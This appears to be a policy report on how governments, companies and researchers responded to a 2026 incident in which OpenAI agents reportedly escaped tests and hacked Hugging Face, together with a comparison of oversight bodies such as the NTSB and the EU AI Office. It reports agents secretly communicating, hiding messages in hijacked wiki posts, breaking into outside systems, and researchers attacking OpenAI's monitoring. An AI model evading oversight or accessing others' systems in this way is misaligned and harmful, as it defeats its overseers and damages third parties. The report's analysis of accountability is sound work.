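On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team posted on LinkedIn that SB 53 should go further by requiring companies to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

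Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller developers would find them harder to afford. OpenAI had made much the same argument to Governor Newsom in 2025, when it opposed state requirements. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary.

Neither OpenAI's request nor Newsom's recommendations of 18 November have changed the Act so far.

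### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside account of the break-in came from METR, a private organisation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune (2026), compared with 37 for the technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

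OpenAI limited the researchers to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. It could also remove any information that was not already public, except a general description of the terms. METR wrote that the report noted any removal important to its conclusions.

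These limits excluded the question of whether OpenAI should have acted sooner, which legislators and lawyers most wanted answered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and hacking tests resumed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the outside researchers had done a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

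METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also disclosed a conflict that an air crash investigator does not have. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they wrote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. However, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

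METR also returned to the subject more regularly than most public bodies. According to METR's *Updates*, it published advice on how to investigate such incidents on 28 July, and its president testified to the Senate on 30 September. On 22 October it reported that one employee each from METR and Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR could afford this work partly because donors had promised it about $71 million in six months, while Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. In November OpenAI included METR in its programme of embedded assessments, so the work may continue for as long as OpenAI allows it.

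### The reports to Brussels

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU AI Office. According to *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank cep, it had no clear duty to do so because the main model was unreleased. The AI Office was more directly involved than Cal OES, which had told legislators that it was not owed a report.

The AI Office's powers to enforce the Act began on 2 August, and cep counts enforcement from then. The Office first used those powers formally on 24 August, when it sent general requests for information. It would probably have sent these without the break-in, unlike its separate questions about OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. By 14 October the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations, Euronews reported.

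Two more OpenAI incidents became public in September, both of which had begun in the spring. In the first, agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts, Reuters linked them to OpenAI on 4 September, and the company confirmed the link the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had detected the takeover.

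The second incident involved RubyGems, the software service that OpenAI's agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers published their account on 11 September. A week later a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly.

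The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on the record that it had received a report of the wiki incident from OpenAI, according to The Next Web, which cited Reuters. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident, but this was a passing remark in an article about something else, and Regnier's confirmation is better evidence. The report's date is still secret, so OpenAI may have filed it only after the story became public.

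The publicity led OpenAI to disclose further cases of misbehaving models on 16 September and to announce an internal framework for reporting them faster, which it had promised less than two weeks earlier. The AI Office's investigation seems to be continuing. In November the Office briefed one of the Act's advisory bodies on enforcement and incidents, but the Commission has not announced any fine or order over the agents.

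### Congress in September

House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August, in two letters with 51 signatures in total. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* summarises their main question as how the agents escaped and who, if anyone, was watching. But in early September, Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) described Washington as slow to respond.

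The bill in that headline was the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 3 September. Under it, NIST would write standards for organisations that use AI agents. A day later, Wiener and two other state legislators, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on AI companies to agree a safety pact, as KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

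Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was the most persistent member of Congress. In a letter dated 9 September, he told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was opening an investigation because of "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The evidence was OpenAI's own report. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that Hawley called it "reckless" not to have done more once researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and complained about the report's redactions. He asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October.

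Hawley could do this because he chaired a Senate subcommittee, though its remit of disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census did not obviously include AI. Divided jurisdiction wasted homeland security officials' time after 2001, but in this case it let a determined chairman take up AI, which had no committee of its own.

On 10 September Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to the information they needed to judge its models' risks. OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to the investigation it had published. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) suggests that the senators were also reacting to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly resigned over safety two days earlier. The same week, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI"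 and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. He also scheduled a private briefing for senators for 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists among the speakers Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who had investigated OpenAI.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Altman declined to appear, but METR's president, Chris Painter, testified. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley argued developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, but that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

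A day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court, seeking an order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". Like the citizen suits of the 1970s, the lawsuit could draw public attention back to the break-in on the court's timetable, although LASST is suing the company and not a regulator.

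Congress has passed no law in response to the breach. In September, the privacy professionals' association IAPP judged legislation unlikely before the November elections, although members of both parties were keeping AI near the top of the agenda. As far as the public record shows, Hawley has not published answers to his 16 questions.

### The silence of the safety institutes

Neither CAISI nor the UK AI Security Institute appears to have published anything about its response to the breach. CAISI had lost its director the day before OpenAI's announcement and could no longer publish assessments, though its staff may have examined the incident privately.

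NIST, CAISI's parent agency, helped write October's voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, told Mission Local that the United States should create an "AI Safety Institute" to regulate the kind of training he blamed for the incident. CAISI had that name until 2025, but it has never had the power to regulate.

The UK institute had tested one of the models before the breach. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, complicated cyber operations. Officials who read the institute's work therefore had some warning of what such a model could do.

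Two incident databases also recorded the break-in. The OECD's monitor filed it under the title *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), and the AI Incident Database listed it as incident 1604. The second entry was still growing in late September, when a group called Parse published a reconstruction of the agents' activity.

### What set off each response

The table below lists 41 public events between 16 July and early December. "New incident" means the first public account of a different incident, whoever revealed it. Letters and bills from individual legislators count as the work of politicians. Hearings count as decisions by standing bodies, as do actions by attorneys general or executive agencies. Newsom's recommendations are also in this category because a state agency drafted them. "Outside group" covers researchers and campaigners who acted without a company's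 invitation.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Company's choice |
| 20 July | OpenAI discloses that another model escaped a test | New incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models broke into Hugging Face | Company's choice |
| 23 July | The White House is monitoring the incident | Standing body's decision |
| 24 July | Reuters reports that OpenAI did not notice for a week | Journalist |
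| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report | Company's choice |
| 28 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI publish more details | Company's choice |
| 29 July | OpenAI announces the METR and Redwood investigation | Company's choice |
| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general demand transparency from OpenAI | Standing body's decision |
| Early August | OpenAI staff give details at a security conference | Company's choice |
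| 10 August | California Assembly committee holds a hearing | Standing body's decision |
| 10 August | House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic | Politician |
| 17–21 August | OpenAI says it will slow model development | Company's choice |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53 | Company's choice |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | Standing body's decision |
| 24 August | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Standing body's decision |
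| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Company's choice |
| 3 September | House members introduce the Stop Rogue AI Act | Politician |
| 4 September | Reuters ties OpenAI's agents to the wiki | New incident |
| 4 September | Three state legislators call for a safety pact | Politician |
| By 6 September | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Standing body's decision |
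| 7–10 September | Sanders announces a bill to pause advanced AI | Politician |
| 9 September | Hawley opens an investigation | Politician |
| 10 September | Van Hollen asks for access for federal agencies | Politician |
| 11 September | Researchers reveal the RubyGems incident | New incident |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses more cases and a reporting framework | Company's choice |
| 18 September | Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no RubyGems report | Journalist |
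| 25 September | Parse publishes its reconstruction | Outside group |
| 29 September | LASST sues OpenAI | Outside group |
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | Standing body's decision |
| October | NIST and two security agencies issue guidance | Standing body's decision |
| 22 October | METR reports weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring | Company's choice |
| 15 November | California sues OpenAI | Standing body's decision |
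| 18 November | Newsom publishes recommendations | Standing body's decision |
| November | OpenAI announces embedded assessments | Company's choice |
| November | AI Office briefs an advisory body on incidents | Standing body's decision |
| Month unclear | OpenAI reports the break-in to the AI Office | Legal duty |
| Month unclear | OpenAI reports the wiki incident to the AI Office | Legal duty |
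| By 10 August | Anthropic discloses escapes by its own agents | New incident |
| By mid-September | Meta discloses unauthorised access by its models | New incident |
| By 14 October | AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents | Standing body's decision |

The last five entries appear separately in the monthly count because their exact month is uncertain.

| What set it off | July | August | September | October | November | Month unclear | Total |
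|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's choice | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Standing body's decision | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Politician | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| New incident | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Legal duty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Journalist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside group | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 13 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 41 |

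The entries came mainly from companies in July and from politicians in September. By November, three of the four came from standing bodies. The lawsuit and Newsom's recommendations took months to prepare, and one would expect offices with permanent staff to continue such work after others have moved on.

The offices created or equipped to deal with AI did much less. Only three of the 41 events were decisions by the AI Office, and none were decisions by Cal OES, CAISI or the UK institute. Legal duties to report produced two events, both in the EU, and OpenAI may have made those reports partly out of caution. In the United States, attorneys general and legislative committees did most of the official work, relying heavily on what companies and journalists had published.

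The categories involve some judgement, because Bird, Bonta and Steve Marshall, Alabama's attorney general, are elected politicians. If the four entries led by attorneys general moved to the politicians' row, standing bodies would have 8 events and politicians 10. The count also gives a LinkedIn post the same weight as a lawsuit, and it misses anything that happened in private, so CAISI or the FBI could have worked on the case every day since July and still have no entry. October may look quieter than it was, because news coverage makes the first weeks of an incident much easier to reconstruct than the later ones.

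A bigger difficulty is that new incidents kept reviving interest in the breach. It hurt nobody and produced no television pictures, so it could have faded from attention within weeks. But OpenAI's other incidents came out one after another, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also accessed outside systems during tests, according to an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Warnings from AI company employees added to the pressure. More than 1,000 signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local.

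Some of the responses followed from the original break-in alone. Alabama's subpoena grew out of the attorneys general's letter, and Hawley's investigation grew out of a report that OpenAI had promised in July. California might also have sued over the break-in alone, since Bonta's office says it was involved from the start. But the state's complaint relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and Newsom's office cited dozens of escapes as a reason for its recommendations. If the models had escaped only once, the state would have had a weaker case and less reason to keep going until November.

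## Which features let a body hold attention?

A body can return to an incident only if it still exists. Downs thought institutions founded while interest is high nearly always survive. Later research on American agencies suggests he was too confident.

### How long agencies last

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman largely supported Downs in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 organisations that existed inside federal departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, about 85 per cent, were still there in 1973.

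Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted far more closures than Kaufman. Of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 (59 per cent) had closed by the end of 1997. The article gives the proportion as 62 per cent, but The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study, *Bureaucratic Deaths*, has the correct figure. Dividing the closures by the agencies' combined years of existence gives a rate of nearly 4 per cent a year, compared with about 0.3 per cent for Kaufman's organisations.

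Much of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's results comes from which agencies they counted. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed on two dates, so he missed any that opened in 1933 and closed in 1945. He also left out agencies outside the departments. Lewis included both kinds, along with some bodies that politicians meant to be temporary.

Lewis also counts an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff carried on elsewhere. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration in 1973, for example, four older narcotics agencies disappeared and count as closures, even though the government was stepping up its work on drugs. Officials rarely give up a task, so government work lasts much longer than the offices that do it. But when the work moves, the new office may not share the old one's priorities, as happened when FEMA joined DHS.

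Politics was one of the main causes of closure. Lewis found that an agency was about two thirds more likely to close in a given year if the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The risk was greatest when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House when the agency was created and the other party then took both. In the first year of such a change, the risk was more than three and a half times as high. In Britain, too, new ministers tended to close agencies their predecessors had set up, especially those in the news.

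Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those that presidents or officials created, though Kaufman had found no such difference. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) estimated that a statute raises an agency's chance of lasting fifty years by 20 to 30 percentage points. Rules that reserve some seats for each party also help, as do fixed terms for an agency's leaders, though the evidence on fixed terms is weaker. About 48 per cent of regulators would last fifty years, against 25 per cent of other agencies.

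Lewis explains these results by arguing that an agency out of the president's reach stays closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. He had no way to measure the agencies' policies, so this part of the argument is an assumption. There are exceptions in both directions. Nixon created EPA through a reorganisation plan, which Lewis classes as executive action, yet it has lasted 56 years, probably because Congress kept giving it new statutory duties. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, had been backed by statute since 1972, but a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995.

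An office can also survive without holding attention. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, point out that governments have reason to avoid closing an agency, because closure is irreversible and a replacement takes money and effort. A government that dislikes an office may therefore find it easier to keep it and stop its reports, as happened to CAISI. Such an office would count as a survivor in Lewis's data.

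### The National Transportation Safety Board

Congress has made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) unusually hard to silence. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, whose agencies it often had to criticise, and became fully independent in 1974. The law requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, so nobody has to decide that a plane crash deserves an inquiry. It also investigates serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It had 416 employees in September 2025 and a budget of $145 million, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

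The president nominates the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board, and the Senate confirms them. A member whose term has ended may stay until a successor arrives, so the Senate cannot empty the board just by failing to vote on nominees. In April 2026, two of the four members were serving on expired terms. Members can still lose their seats through dismissal. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, although the statute allows removal only for misconduct or poor performance.

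The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. The transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to the department. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years, and 1,143 were still open at the end of September 2025.

In 2025 NTSB closed 67 recommendations because the recipients had done enough and 9 because they had not, an acceptance rate of 88 per cent. The long-run rate is a little lower, at almost 82 per cent after 12,100 recommendations, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*. These rates are flattering, because NTSB itself judges what is acceptable, and the 2025 figure leaves out recommendations that recipients have neither accepted nor clearly refused. Some recipients do very little. The Federal Railroad Administration, for example, had acted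 on only five of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

Even so, an investigation gives NTSB several occasions to bring up the same accident. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes urgent recommendations in March, which the transport secretary acted on immediately, and a three-day hearing that summer. Around the first anniversary, the board held its final public meeting on the collision and issued 50 recommendations. In July 2026 its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, was still pressing Congress. She acknowledged that legislators had taken "historic steps", but NTSB warned that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the problems.

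The annual report also lists the board's own failures. About twenty pages cover pipeline and rail accidents whose required investigations the board had not completed. Because the law requires these investigations, Congress hears about the backlog every year, although the requirement does not guarantee the board enough investigators.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, after Russian spies had entered federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds, President Biden signed an executive order to create a similar body for major hacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, inside DHS. Its roughly 15 members came from government and the security industry and had other full-time jobs. They could not compel anyone to give evidence, and no law required them to take a particular case. The order told them to start with SolarWinds, but DHS had them start with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used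 piece of free software.

The board could still be effective. In April 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from stealing officials' emails the previous year, and called the company's security culture inadequate. Two months later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had to answer questions about the findings before a House committee.

The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies, when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, and the inquiry ended without a report. Congress did not vote on the dismissals.

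Neither board could order companies to do anything, but both produced reports that powerful organisations had to answer. NTSB has a statute, full-time staff and a duty to investigate, all of which the cyber board lacked. NTSB also holds attention because voters understand its subject. Most people fly or know someone who does, and a plane crash is hard to hide. Major hacks and AI escapes often stay secret until a company or an outside researcher discloses them, so investigators in those fields need legal rights to evidence even more than NTSB does.

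No AI equivalent exists yet. The closest proposal seems to be GovAI's call for independent investigators, but that is a think tank's recommendation, not a bill. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for more federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, though Wei and Heim (2025) judge in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that it mostly concerns security breaches. An executive order could create an AI review board quickly after a shock, but the same president or the next one could dismiss its members just as quickly.

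### What other industries learned about incident reports

An investigative body can only examine incidents it hears about. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that these systems usually aim either to help an industry learn from its mistakes or to hold companies responsible. Few do both, because the threat of a fine makes people less frank.

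Governments mostly make reporting compulsory for severe harm, such as deaths, and collect near misses through voluntary schemes. Compulsory reports can change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of American states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13 per cent fewer complaints about data breaches. Carmakers have exploited vague rules too, by telling NHTSA that faults were not related to safety. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is vague enough for AI companies to do something similar.

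A purely compulsory reporting system would miss most of what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. The Hugging Face break-in was much closer to the harmless incidents.

The most admired voluntary scheme is aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million hazard reports from pilots and other staff since 1975. NASA runs it and removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration can use the reports for enforcement only in exceptional cases. This arrangement does not always work as well in other industries. When the railway regulator set up a version, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left.

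Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be as cooperative as airlines. AI companies compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of aviation's other schemes, but AI company employees have almost none. Anonymity would protect an engineer who feared being fired, but it would make it hard for officials to ask follow-up questions. Most compulsory systems avoid this problem by requiring the company to identify itself, at least to the government.

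Who receives the reports also matters. Airline staff trust NASA partly because it does not regulate airlines. A regulator also has a reason not to ask for reports if a long list of incidents would make its work look bad. But compulsory reports normally go to regulators, because regulators can act on them. California's arrangement has the drawbacks of both kinds of recipient, since Cal OES cannot act on the reports but may pass them to the Attorney General, who can.

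China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with compulsory reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, by Wei and Heim's count. China's rules, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer generative AI to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about "illegal content". In China that term includes political speech the government has banned, so the mandate is at least partly a tool of censorship. It might not cover a model that escaped from a test.

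Wei and Heim focus mainly on safety, and their advice does not always suit the goal of keeping an incident on the government agenda. Engineers can learn a great deal from a confidential report that gives senators nothing to ask about. Aviation serves both purposes through separate systems, NASA's for candid reports of near misses and the NTSB's for public investigations. American AI laws have so far not created either kind of system.

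### Could a new office make people stop worrying?

A standing body might reduce attention to a problem, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. After a frightening event, politicians could announce a new office and the public could conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem, leaving only the affected companies watching. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that regulatory laws often reassure a scattered public while organised groups get the practical benefits.

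The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, fits Edelman's account quite well. Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, quotes a lobbyist's estimate that the law settled "no more than 25 percent of the details" and left regulators to write the rest. The Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote to prepare for the agencies' rulemaking. A lobbyist for AARP, which represents older Americans, expected to lose the advantage of public outrage once the decisions moved out of public view.

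Lavertu then examined 247 major laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that agencies got more freedom on subjects the public usually ignores. By one measure, laws on those subjects contained 48 per cent more provisions delegating decisions to agencies than laws on subjects the public follows. Because the difference was mainly between subjects, it does not prove that delegation reduces public attention. Legislators may simply delegate more on subjects that already interest few people.

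Experiments on reassurance have had mixed results. *Stories of Policy Success and Failure* (Thorson and Pralle, 2024) reports a small pilot with 398 Americans. Each read a short news article, stamped "Success" or "Failure", about an existing policy on child health, schools or the environment. Those who read about failure trusted the government less to handle the issue, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. But the two groups thought the issue equally important and were equally willing to help a charity working on it, so the pilot found no evidence that success makes people complacent.

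Other researchers did find complacency. Thorson and Pralle describe a 2014 study by Shepherd and Kay, in which people who read that the government was handling economic and environmental disasters competently became less politically engaged than people who read about its incompetence. In another experiment, good news about carbon emissions made people feel less threatened and so less inclined to act. These studies measured reactions shortly after a single article, so they are only indirect evidence about how founding an agency affects people over several years.

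A different worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions start out energetic, lose public support and gradually come to protect the industry. George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. The usual example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares and in forty years did not let one new company join the major airlines. Senate hearings in 1975 drew public attention to the arrangement, Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the board closed in 1985.

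Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars often allege capture on thin evidence. There is no good evidence that AI companies have captured the safety institutes, but the institutes depend on the companies' consent. Their staff therefore have the same reason to be tactful that METR's researchers admitted to having at OpenAI.

Defenders of standing bodies can reply that these bodies can improve safety even after the public loses interest. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed off the coast of Washington State, killing all ten people on board. The NTSB traced the accident to a missing lock ring in the tail controls and recommended changes to the aircraft's maintenance. By April 2026 the manufacturer had rewritten its manual and warned operators about unapproved parts, and the NTSB had closed three recommendations. Few people outside the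 industry were probably still thinking about lock rings by then, but the changes made future passengers safer.

That reply is convincing where a repair is cheap and the recipient is willing. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, has little to gain from defending a faulty manual. The railway regulator's record suggests that quiet persistence works much less well when an organisation does not want to act. A body then has to be able to involve the public, a court or a legislature again, as the NTSB did over the Washington collision. An office that chooses to work quietly can still do this, but only if it has kept the right to publish.

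### Seven bodies compared

The table scores seven bodies on their legal basis and the five channels. A channel scores 2 if it works regularly without depending on anyone's goodwill, 1 if it is weak, optional or untested, and 0 if it is missing. Legal basis scores 2 if legislators wrote the body or its main duties into law, and 0 if the executive could abolish the body on its own.

Each score concerns the subject the body took on: pollution for EPA, terrorism for DHS, transport accidents for NTSB, and AI for the others. The scores describe early December 2026 and involve a good deal of judgement. For example, the EU AI Office's 1 for enforcement would become a 2 if the office completed a few cases. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a body can do well with only some of the channels, as NTSB does without any power to enforce safety.

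| Body | Legal basis | Flow of new facts | Deadlines | Investigations and tracked recommendations | Enforcement and lawsuits | Staff, money and supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 2: statutes set its duties | 2: regular pollution data, despite cuts to research | 2: dated duties that citizens can enforce in court | 0: it regulates instead | 2: it sues polluters, and campaigners sue it | 2: about 12,400 staff and organised allies, despite heavy losses |
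| DHS | 2: a 2002 statute created it | 1: threat warnings, at officials' discretion | 1: a yearly budget, but other dates slip | 0: it disbanded its cyber review board | 1: lawsuits played a small part | 2: grants and contracts created loyal clients |
| NTSB | 2: independent by statute since 1974 | 2: it must investigate every civil air accident | 1: the transport secretary must reply but need not agree | 2: it follows each recommendation until it closes it | 0: it cannot regulate or penalise unsafe companies | 2: 416 staff and a budget that has grown since 2000 |
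| Cal OES | 2: SB 53 sets its duties | 1: company reports, but only an anonymous yearly summary for the public | 1: the summary has a due date but no penalty | 0: no duty to investigate or recommend | 1: only the Attorney General can sue | 1: a permanent agency with few known AI specialists |
| EU AI Office | 2: the AI Act sets its powers | 1: detailed reports that stay secret | 1: companies have deadlines, but the Office has few | 1: it can investigate but need not publish | 1: large fines are possible, but it has imposed none | 1: a small expert staff and a few campaign groups |
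| CAISI (now CAISSI) | 0: no statute | 0: no model assessments since June 2026 | 0: none | 0: no duty to examine incidents | 0: no powers | 1: respected staff and allies in Congress, but little money |
| UK AI Security Institute | 0: no statute | 1: useful test results, published by choice | 0: none | 0: it tests models but does not track repairs | 0: no powers | 1: £66 million a year, which depends on ministers |
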